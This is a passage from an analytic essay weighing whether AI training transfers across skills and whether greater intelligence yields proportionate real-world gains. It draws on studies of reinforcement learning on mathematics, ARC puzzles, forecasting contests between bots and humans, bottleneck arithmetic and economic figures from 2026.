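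Reed's first premise is that getting good at most things takes practice. As evidence, he cites models that outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but lose at noughts and crosses. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for reinforcement learning. Each environment consists of a task, a setting to work in and a way to grade the result. Mechanize says one engineer spends about a week building each environment to address a single failure that somebody noticed in a leading model. Reed argues that if skills transferred well, companies would not need to repair models one failure at a time.

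That inference is weaker than it looks. A company might pay for a week of work on one failure because that is the quickest way to please a customer, even if the training also helps elsewhere. Epoch AI makes the same point about developers' spending on specialised data.

Reed's second premise is that AI companies lack the data their models need to practise most jobs. Programmers have left billions of lines of their actual work online, but negotiators and company founders have left mostly descriptions and advice. Learning from those is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. His example is the card game Dominion, which Claude can discuss convincingly but does not play very well.

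One objection is that better learning methods could work with less data. Reed answers that for many jobs the relevant data don't exist, so even a method a thousand times as efficient would learn nothing. Whether data are relevant, though, depends on how well a learner can apply what it learned elsewhere. A founder raising money for the first time has never practised it, but she has read about it, has haggled over other things, and knows how people behave when they are unsure. By counting the relevant data as "zero", Reed assumes that a model couldn't use experience of that sort.

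Reed also doubts that companies can simulate the missing practice. A simulation needs a grader, and a bad grader rewards the wrong behaviour. Some information also does not exist until people act. Nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product before it goes on sale, so even a perfect simulator could not supply it. Reed compares this to a twelve-hour board game for which he spends weeks planning strategies that the other players ruin within about five minutes. He concludes that models will have to learn most jobs by doing them in the real economy, or in a costly copy of it that AI companies build for themselves.

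Sutskever accepts much of this. He told Patel that he expects even a superintelligent system to go through a period of trial and error in each job, and Patel added that copies of one model could learn different jobs and then combine what they had learned. But Sutskever expects a better learner to need much less experience. He also has a partial answer to the problem of grading. A teenager can tell that she is driving badly without an examiner because she has what engineers call a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going. He suspects that emotions provide part of this estimate in people. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks.

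Reed replies that a data centre full of AI researchers could not tell a good learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to try it on. *LatentGym* (2026) offers some evidence against this. It used reinforcement learning to train a model on sequences of related games, including Wordle and number guessing, so that the model could use what it discovered in one round in the next. When the hidden patterns in the games were new, this model earned 26% more reward on average than one trained on single games. It also outperformed the original model in all four games it had not trained on. Artificial games can therefore teach a model to learn from experience to some extent, although they are much more alike than real jobs.

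### Training on mathematics and testing on everything else

Researchers can measure transfer directly by training a model in one subject and testing it in others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 models trained to reason and found that most of those that excelled at mathematics had not improved in other areas. They then ran a controlled experiment with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with little training beyond pre-training.

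One copy of a model was trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems alone and was rewarded only for correct answers. Its average on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.7% to 53.8%. Its scores also rose from 29.7% to 40.6% in programming and from 42.6% to 57.7% on difficult science questions. Another copy was trained to imitate a larger model's worked solutions to the same problems. It also improved at mathematics, but its score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%.

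The newest experiment of this kind is less encouraging. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma 3 on 48,000 mathematics problems. Each model made about 1.6 million attempts, and the researchers tested it on 18 benchmarks before and after. Some of the scores, in percent, were:

| Benchmark | Subject | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
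|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| CoQA | Questions about a passage | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| ToolUse | Using software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
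| IFEval | Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Qwen improved on eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. But Gemma is a poor test of transfer because it hardly improved at mathematics, gaining about two points on average compared with Qwen's twelve.

Some of the apparent transfer is probably not an improvement in reasoning. Qwen's score for answering questions about a passage more than quadrupled, most likely because the untrained model rambled and the trained one had learned to give an answer and stop. On ACPBench, a planning test, Huan and colleagues found that training on mathematics raised Qwen's score by about 55 points, from 10.7% to 65.4%, while Cheng and colleagues found a gain of about 12 points, from 54.3% to 66.1%. The trained models scored almost the same, so the gains differ mainly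 because the two teams tested the untrained model differently.

Smaller studies found similar results. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found little transfer from mathematics to programming, science or logic, and its largest models got worse at one kind of logic puzzle. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared four subjects and found that training on one improved performance on another in nine of the twelve possible pairings. Training on mathematics helped the other subjects most, and writing database queries improved least from training on other subjects.

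Cheng and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen on the same mathematics problems plus 5,000 programming problems. With the same number of training steps, it scored 46.2% on AIME 2024, a mathematics test, compared with 33.1% for the copy trained only on mathematics. This seems to conflict with the view of Goldfeder and colleagues, who expect a specialist to beat a system that spreads its capacity over unrelated tasks. Programming may be too closely related to mathematics to count against their view, but then it is hard to know in advance which tasks belong to the same specialism.

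### Why some training carries over

Cheng and colleagues explain these uneven results by separating the choice of a strategy from its execution. They compared Qwen's solutions before and after the mathematics training, with 16 attempts at each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model tried three methods and the trained model used the same one all 16 times. Training had mostly made certain strategies more common. The model improves in other subjects where those strategies work and gets worse in subjects that need a strategy training has made rare.

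Thorndike and Woodworth reached a similar conclusion in 1901, when they attributed transfer between two tasks to the elements the tasks share. A language model's tasks may share something as broad as checking an answer before giving it, so learning can transfer much further than it did for people estimating the areas of rectangles.

A related question is whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use its old ones more reliably. Suppose a model always solves half of a set of problems and has a 1% chance of solving each of the others on each attempt. It scores about 50% with one attempt per problem, but solves nearly all of them with 1,024. If training makes it always solve 70% of the problems and never solve the rest, it scores 70% with any number of attempts, which is higher than before with one attempt but lower with 1,024.

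Similarly, mathematics training doubled Qwen's single-attempt score on AIME 2024 from 16% to 33%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90% to 83%. On BoxNet, a puzzle the original model rarely solved, the single-attempt score rose, and the share solved at least once also rose, from 34% to 51%. In the strategy comparison, 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a method that did not appear in any of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. So the training mostly changed how often the model used what it had learned in pre-training, with some exceptions.

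*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reached a compatible result by training models on ordinary chat requests, with another model grading the replies. The models improved at mathematics and programming nearly as much as models trained on mathematics. Practice at mathematics can hardly have caused this improvement. More probably, both kinds of training bring out abilities that the model already had from pre-training. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) similarly proposes that in systems that work through a computer's command line, reinforcement learning seems to change how a model combines its basic skills more than it changes the skills themselves.

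A method can also fail to carry over to a harder version of the same task. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) gave a small model the code of a function and an output, and asked for several inputs that would produce it. Suppose the function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, and the output is 314. The first digit of the input must be 3 or 8, the second 1 or 6, and the third 4 or 9. Working backwards like this gives a solution immediately, whereas ignoring the structure means searching through a thousand three-digit strings.

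After reinforcement learning, the model worked backwards in 85% of cases and got about 90% right, even on functions it had never seen. When the functions also changed the length of the string, its accuracy fell to 6%. It could still have worked backwards, but it usually listed possible strings instead, often until it ran out of space. Pang and Wang then trained another copy on a set of tasks, half of which had only one right answer. These tasks were less like the final test and no harder overall, but they made working backwards more certain to succeed. The new copy worked backwards almost twice as often on the hard problems and did much better.

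The 6% result resembles the case of Sutskever's first student. But the remedy was a different kind of practice, which did not have to resemble the test. Studies of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with software tools, also find that varied practice carries over, up to a point. Models in *CrossEnv* (2026) trained on jobs of at most 14 steps and improved on jobs of 24 to 28, though the smallest model's performance fell late in training. In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), a model that practised in computer-generated environments gained 0.63 on the study's scale on new but similar problems, but only 0.16 to 0.24 when the kind of decision changed. It also improved on outside tests that shared no tasks with its training. In one, which involved running a shop, it made 3.4 times as much money as the original model, which went bankrupt in one of its five runs.

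These results are evidence against the strict reading of Reed's first premise, that each ability needs its own practice, and against his doubts about simulation, at least for software. They support a weaker claim, that training helps less with tasks that are less like it. The models tested were far smaller than the leading ones, and larger models might apply their training to new tasks better or have less left to gain.

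### Puzzles designed to resist practice

Chollet tried to build a benchmark that systems could not master through practice alone. Each puzzle in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising answers should not help. Chollet wanted a system to handle problems that neither it nor its developers had anticipated.

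Hackett, in *The biggest mistake in AI research*, argues that developers anticipated the ARC puzzles anyway. The ARChitects, the team that won the 2024 ARC Prize competition, scored 53.5% with a language model they had trained on large numbers of artificial puzzles. They also generated variations of each test puzzle and trained the model again on these before it answered. In 2025 the organisers made the puzzles harder, and a team from Nvidia won with 24%, using a modified version of the same system and more and better artificial puzzles. Hackett concludes that the benchmark rewarded the heavy practice it was supposed to rule out. He says the same of OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.5% on the original puzzles in December 2024, at a cost of $456,000 for a hundred puzzles.

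ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, replaced the grids with small interactive games. The games come without instructions, so players have to find out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. People could solve all of them, but the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports a score of 79% on the standard setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

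Within eight months of the March scores, language models had shown that they could cope with unfamiliar situations, but it is less clear what they had gained. They may have become better at exploring and forming hypotheses, which would help in any new place. Or their developers may have built thousands of similar games for them to practise on, as the ARC competitors did with grids. Chollet's definition of intelligence can separate these possibilities only if one knows how much relevant practice a model had, which its score does not show. The rise from 70.3% to 100% came instead from changing the setup around a model, which does not alter its weights.

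### Uneven results in real work

OpenAI's own research shows jaggedness in a less artificial setting. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they received in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The October success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

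The doubling in seven months looks like broad progress, while the 54-point gap suggests separate skills. Reed would expect a shortage of data to explain such a gap, but that is probably not the cause here, because OpenAI does both jobs itself and has records of both. One job might instead be harder than the other, or easier to grade. People's skills are uneven too. An engineer who is excellent at monitoring training runs might write poor serving code at first, but unlike an AI system, she would expect to improve over the following months by doing the job.

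An AI system's skills can be uneven even within a single field such as programming. Reed reports that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real programs. A solution can pass every test and still be clumsy or ignore the project's conventions. A person who could repair such difficult faults would normally have learned those conventions along the way. In October 2026 the company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, which grades code changes on whether a maintainer would accept them. A month later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison.

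Now that someone has turned a maintainer's judgement into a score, developers can train for it, and the gap will probably narrow. Developers have improved models this way many times, and a company that keeps doing so could end up with a system that seems general to everyone who uses it. The deep and contingent explanations would still predict different results on work that nobody has graded. Models should improve at that work too if one ability underlies most tasks, but fall behind on it if developers are adding skills separately. The experiments with mathematics suggest something in between, with real improvement in neighbouring subjects and little or none in more distant ones.

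## Whether more intelligence matters less than its application

If developers found a way to make AI better at nearly everything, including work that nobody had ever graded, the result might still disappoint them for either of two reasons. Intelligence does not help at all with some problems. For example, even the most intelligent mind could not predict a fair coin toss better than a child. With other problems, intelligence helps only in combination with something else, as a brilliant surgeon gets little done without an operating theatre. Supplying what is missing can help only with this second kind of problem.

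Both possibilities count against independence of value, the idea that more intelligence is worth having before anyone has a use for it. How strongly they count against it depends on how much of the world is like the coin and how much of a typical job is thinking.

### A brain in a jar

Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that our environment currently limits our intelligence more than our brains do. He was attacking predictions of an intelligence explosion, which in his view treated the mind as a "brain in jar" that could become arbitrarily intelligent whatever its situation. He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, because it comes prepared for hands, a mouth and a moving head. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago, he argued, would never have learned to read and would have met few intellectual challenges. He also argued that if brains determined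 what people achieve, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power over their circumstances, and mostly they don't.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He agrees that no mind works without a situation, but argues that this was already true of chimpanzees and did not stop humans from becoming far more capable than them. He also thinks exceptional people are a poor guide to what a better mind could do, because human brains are all much alike. Einstein's was not 100 times as large as his neighbours' or 10,000 times as fast. More generally, Yudkowsky objects that Chollet shows only that some limit exists, then assumes it is low. He compares this to assuming that a fireproof suit would protect someone standing next to a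 supernova because a supernova is not infinitely hot.

Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, the forerunner of AlphaZero, which surpassed human knowledge of Go after only three days of playing against itself. He asks anyone who thinks a single AI could not overtake human science in the same way to explain what makes science different. A reasonable answer is that nobody has a complete simulation of a clinical trial or an election. AlphaGo Zero could play nearly five million games in those three days because the rules of Go are a complete simulation of the game, and losing does no harm.

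Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this point with self-driving cars in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. The cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but it took over two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replies in *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. On this view, the two decades mostly reflect how much data those systems needed, and a better learner would need less. The reply is fair, although teenagers have many years of practice at seeing and moving before their first lesson.

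Chollet also claimed that science advances at a steady, linear pace, even though each discovery helps with the next. Yudkowsky points to world GDP, which has grown exponentially, but he broadly agrees about recent science and blames bureaucracy. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Each added researcher in that field clearly contributes less than before, but it is harder to say what the same number of researchers would achieve if they thought better.

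### A rounder ball

Chollet restated his view in March 2026, in posts that the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog, Noahpinion. He wrote that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper bound, so raising it is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, further improvement is marginal. He acknowledged that individual people fall a little short of the bound and that machines will have more speed and memory, but he thought people could get most of those advantages from tools.

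The upper bound fits his definition of intelligence as efficient learning, but the definition doesn't tell us how close people already are to that bound. If the best possible learner needs 100 examples to master some task, a person who needs 125 can cut that number by only a fifth, whereas a person who needs 10,000 could become 100 times as efficient. Nobody knows which of these real people resemble, and the answer probably varies from task to task. Smith had suggested something similar a year earlier. He wrote that talking to Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like any fairly smart man when discussing where to have lunch, perhaps because nobody can be much better than that at choosing lunch.

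Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, agrees that people learn remarkably well from few examples, but thinks this holds only for the kinds of problems our ancestors faced. People can keep about seven things in mind at once, but a protein's shape depends on how a great many parts act on one another. A notebook doesn't help much, because its reader still has to compare the entries a few at a time. Even with supercomputers, biologists struggled for decades before AlphaFold. If Chollet answers that AlphaFold is itself a tool that people built, then his claim about tools covers every AI that people will ever use, and it no longer gives any reason to expect little from more intelligent ones.

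### Error that no reasoner can remove

In statistics, irreducible error is the part of prediction error that no reasoner can remove, because the outcome is partly random or the needed data do not exist. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is high in many important areas and that people already perform close to the limit there.

An example from the MIRI reply helps to test this idea, though Yudkowsky used it for a different purpose. Suppose a coin lands heads 73% of the time. A simple rule, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, estimates the chance of heads after M heads and N tails as

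(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After four heads and no tails, the estimated probability of heads is 5/6. After a few hundred flips, the estimate will be close to 0.73, and from then on a superintelligence could predict the next flip almost no better. Anyone who calls heads every time is right 73% of the time, and no predictor can reduce the remaining 27% error.

Suppose a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails. Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, so someone who relies on it predicts tails every time and is wrong a third of the time. A child who notices the pattern is never wrong. Yet someone who knew only Laplace's rule would see much the same sort of failure here as with a random sequence. An error can look irreducible until somebody finds the pattern, so the fact that nobody has yet done better is weak evidence of a limit.

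AI Futures Project uses the history of forecasting to argue that the best performance so far is not the limit. In 1980 an observer might have thought that no one could predict world events better than professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then found superforecasters, a small group of people with unusually accurate records, and teams of them with statistical tools later did better still. AI Futures Project compares treating the current record as the limit to seeing the fastest human run at 25 miles an hour and taking that for the speed of light. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue in their 2025 book that nothing in physics makes the human brain an upper limit.

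The comparison with running is not quite fair to Narayanan and Kapoor. Forecasting tests often use the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and nobody could know more than that. A forecaster who says 0.7 can expect a score of

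0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21,

and a forecaster who says 0.6 can expect

0.7 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.22.

Being ten percentage points off adds only 0.01 to the score, while chance accounts for 0.21. In a noisy field, competent forecasters will therefore all score near the limit, so it would not be a coincidence for people to be close to it. A small gain in accuracy can still be valuable. If a prediction market puts the chance of an event at 60%, a share that pays a dollar if the event happens costs 60 cents. Someone who knows the real chance is 70% can expect to make 10 cents on each share, a return of 17%.

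The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Smith also quotes, thinks we are limited mostly by a lack of facts. People know relatively few facts about the world and use intelligence to infer the rest. This works very well in mathematics, programming and administration, where the gaps between known facts follow regular patterns and answers are easy to check. But most of what matters, in his view, depends on complex systems, where even a smarter reasoner has to wait for new facts. Chaos makes the problem worse. If a small error in measuring a system doubles every day, measuring twice as precisely extends a forecast by one day, and measuring a thousand times as precisely extends it by only about ten.

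Sosin is right that thinking doesn't produce measurements, but it can get more out of old ones. Johannes Kepler, for example, worked out the shape of the planets' orbits from Tycho Brahe's observations. Thinking can also help people decide what to measure next. How much a better mind could do without new facts depends on how much people have missed in the old ones, and nobody has a general way to estimate that.

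### Bots against forecasters

Based on their view, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predicted the same about persuading people to act against their own interests. Forecasting is much easier to test than persuasion, and by late 2026 AI was very close to the human level at it.

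The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests between ten of its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Most bots are language models with extra software that guides them through researching a question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' score against the professionals in each contest. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

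| Contest | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would turn up about 94% of the time. Human professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before.

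ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, shows a similar trend. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points, about a year of AI progress, and projected parity for November 2026. In July, a little ahead of that projection, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi AI's system ranked above them on questions from prediction markets.

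There are good reasons to be careful with these results. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the bots are being compared with forecasts people made two years ago. Good Judgment has a stake in this objection because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute itself lists the same problem among its caveats. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, points out that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on market questions, so a system can do well by copying it. By 11 August, none of the 527 forecasters the benchmark had tested had beaten that price by a statistically convincing margin. *AI forecasting in 2026* distrusts several papers in which bots beat top human forecasters, because the researchers used questions with known answers, which can leak into what a bot reads.

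Some sceptics have changed their minds anyway. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close. He works with Preseen, a company that makes forecasting bots, but he could also point to the summer's Metaculus Cup, an open tournament that a bot was leading on 20 August, 40 points ahead of the best human.

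So the prediction has survived, because the bots have matched trained people but not clearly surpassed them. The next few years will test it much harder. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander calls this a great test case and expects a decisive answer within two years. If bots level off at the human maximum, he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about other skills too. But that result would be ambiguous if the bots were basing their forecasts on prices that people had set.

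If forecasting bots do pull ahead of top humans, their lead may look small. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander puts the chance of AI going far beyond top humans at about 70%. He roughly estimates that when a prediction market gave 50% to something that later happened, the best possible forecaster would have given it between 54% and 62% on average. He finds that improvement exciting because he usually consults a market to learn whether something is more like 55% or 75% likely.

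### Planes and pilots

Other writers accept that intelligence can rise a long way but argue that other factors will limit what it achieves. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once it has run out of planes, more pilots don't help much. He suggested thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more gets done when intelligence rises and everything else stays the same. He listed five things that could limit a very intelligent AI: the pace of the physical world (cells take time to grow), missing data, problems that are too complex or chaotic, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He still expected AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten, because he thought it would gradually find ways around many of these limits.

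Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that intelligence is the wrong thing to ask about, because the effects of AI depend on power, the ability to change one's environment. A very capable system can have little power if people keep control. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they use this distinction to reject the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labour unnecessary. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* adds that power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. The US president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate, which has little to do with how well the president's brain works in isolation.

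AI Futures Project replies that large differences in intelligence still matter a lot, even if small ones are hard to rank. The two sides are making different comparisons. People's brains are so similar that wealth, office and luck easily outweigh the differences between them. Humans and chimpanzees differ much more, and people decide what happens to chimpanzees, although culture accounts for a good part of that gap. Human careers therefore provide little evidence about a system much more intelligent than any person.

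The distinction between capability and power also explains why a new model might change little at first. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, Narayanan describes four stages that a technology goes through. Researchers invent a method, companies make products from it, some people adopt them early, and then organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own delays. A model can pass the bar exam, but answering exam questions isn't most of a lawyer's work. When electricity arrived, most factory owners at first just replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor. They gained little until they redesigned their factories, which took decades. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, but official projections show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan suspects that this is because a job is more than a bundle of tasks, and he doesn't attribute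 it to any known ability at which radiologists beat AI.

According to Noahpinion, the biologist Ruxandra Teslo likewise blames governance and other frictions for how little has changed since AI became so capable. AI Futures Project expects a superintelligence to help reduce these frictions too, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape. That may work for rules that survive only because nobody has found time to rewrite them, but a cleverer argument may not persuade people who disagree about what a rule should protect.

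### What faster thinking can buy

A formula that the computer engineer Gene Amdahl inspired in 1967, when he was discussing the limits of parallel computers, shows how much a bottleneck matters. Let p be the share of a job's time that goes on thinking, and let s be the factor by which thinking gets faster. The whole job then gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 30 days of thinking and 70 days of waiting for experiments, deliveries and permission. If thinking becomes ten times as fast, the project takes 73 days, which is 1.37 times as fast. If thinking takes no time at all, the project still takes 70 days, which is only 1.43 times as fast. But if 90 of the 100 days were thinking, instant thought would leave ten days of waiting, and the project would go ten times as fast.

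| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking twice as fast | Thinking ten times as fast | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 9.17 | 100 |

Whether a new model is ten times or a million times as fast as a person makes little difference in the top row but a very large difference in the bottom row. Two people can therefore agree about how good AI will get and still disagree sharply about its effects, because they assume different values of p.

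Amodei forecasts that AI will make progress in biology about ten times faster. For instant thinking to achieve that, p, the share of time spent on thinking, would have to be at least 90%. But testing in people alone usually takes six or seven of the ten or more years needed to develop a drug. That puts p at around half or less, so instant thinking would roughly double the pace at best. To reach ten times, AI would have to shorten the rest of the work as well. Amodei thinks it can, partly because trials are slow when drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs only a quarter as many.

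Two guesses in the MIRI reply also imply that AI researchers would change how they work if thinking or computing got faster. Yudkowsky supposed that researchers who could think 1,000 times as fast might make progress 50 times as fast. By the formula, thinking would have to take up 98% of their time before the speedup. He also thought that computers 1,000 times as fast might speed up today's research by as much as five times, which would require researchers to spend 80% of their time waiting for computers. Both cannot be true of the same working day. Yudkowsky did expect the faster thinkers to choose smaller experiments.

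A better AI can also make p smaller. If somebody has to spend ten days checking the AI's work, the project with 30 days of thinking takes 80 days even if the thinking is instant, and the speed-up falls from 1.43 to 1.25. Checking may take less time as systems become more reliable, or when a computer can do it, as with formal proofs.

Progress can look slow for a long time and then speed up sharply. OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of certain research tasks unaided in October 2026. Even if the tasks they completed made up 46% of all research time, and the agents did them instantly, research would go only 1.85 times as fast. If the share doubled to 92%, research would go 12.5 times as fast. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, so a modest effect today is poor evidence that the effect will stay modest. But those last few tasks may take decades to automate.

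### Copies, craft knowledge and "cloud laws"

Smith's position in Noahpinion falls between the two camps. He thinks individual intelligence may well have diminishing returns and that superintelligent machines may never be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. He still expects large gains from AI, for three reasons that don't require it to be much smarter than a person.

Anyone with enough chips can run more copies of an AI, whereas the supply of human minds depends on birth rates. Smith compares this to discovering how to manufacture land in any city. Copies can do whole jobs in parallel, so one slow project doesn't hold up the others. But they still compete for any resources the jobs share, and ten thousand AI chemists gain little if they all have to wait for the same laboratory. This is partly why Smith considers robots so important.

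His second reason concerns knowledge that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chip-making machines. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. No single employee knows how to make them, because the method consists of a great many small tricks spread among many people. Refining rare earths cheaply depends on similar tricks, which Chinese firms took four decades to accumulate. Smith imagines an American refinery that fills its plant with sensors and records its workers' movements, so that an AI can suggest hundreds of small improvements and learn from the ones that fail. The AI would make suggestions quickly, but each trial would still take as long as the chemistry does. Reed's argument that models need data from real work applies here too, though Smith's refinery would be collecting that data.

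The third is the most speculative. Linguists spent decades looking for simple laws of language without much success, and then language models learned to produce fluent text, though no one could say how. Smith suggests that economies, turbulent air and plasma might also follow what he calls cloud laws, which are regular enough for a machine to exploit but too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain. If so, Chollet is wrong that groups of people with ordinary tools can match AI at science, because people can only share what they can put into words.

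Smith presents these as advantages of computers rather than of intelligence, but that distinction depends on how intelligence is defined. A system that finds patterns in more data than any person could handle will achieve more goals in more environments, so Legg and Hutter would call it more intelligent. Chollet would attribute some of its success to speed and memory instead. All three could agree on everything such a system will do and still disagree about whether intelligence has diminishing returns.

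### Mathematics, jobs and productivity in 2026

By November 2026 mathematicians had seen what very capable AI can do in a field with few bottlenecks. Smith mentions an AI model that disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records that an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics. The announcement also covered a more general version of the hypothesis. On the same day, someone else announced a proof of that version produced without AI.

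These successes fit the bottleneck argument well, since mathematics needs no laboratory, licence or customers, and nearly all the work is thinking. They fit less well with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that there are few real-world tasks where human limits are severe enough for AI to far outperform people, as it did in chess. Mathematical research now looks like one of those tasks. New limits have also appeared. Tao used AI to help him understand the solution to the Jacobian conjecture, so human understanding may soon be scarcer than proofs. Smith expects that people will still be needed to decide which mathematics is worth doing.

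The wider economy has changed much less. Smith describes American productivity growth as decent but not amazing and finds no significant disruption of employment. Slightly more people drive long-distance lorries in the United States than a decade ago. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people US employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or they may use AI instead of hiring, which the count would miss.

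Adoption figures can seem to conflict because some count users and others count hours of use. Narayanan cites a survey in which 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The survey's researchers estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. Each of those figures is a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, so the researchers in effect assumed that people get 25% more done in an hour with AI. On the same assumption, using AI for half of all working hours would raise productivity by 12.5%. That would be a large gain for an economy, but it falls short of the transformation that either Amodei or the AI Futures Project describes. For a change that large, AI would have to raise hourly output by much more or take over whole jobs.

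This roughly matches what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, and it should lower estimates of how quickly a capable model changes ordinary work. It is weaker evidence about the AI Futures Project's forecast, which depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces, because those could change a great deal before national statistics showed it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but the economic figures have fit their prediction so far.

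### Where application depends on intelligence

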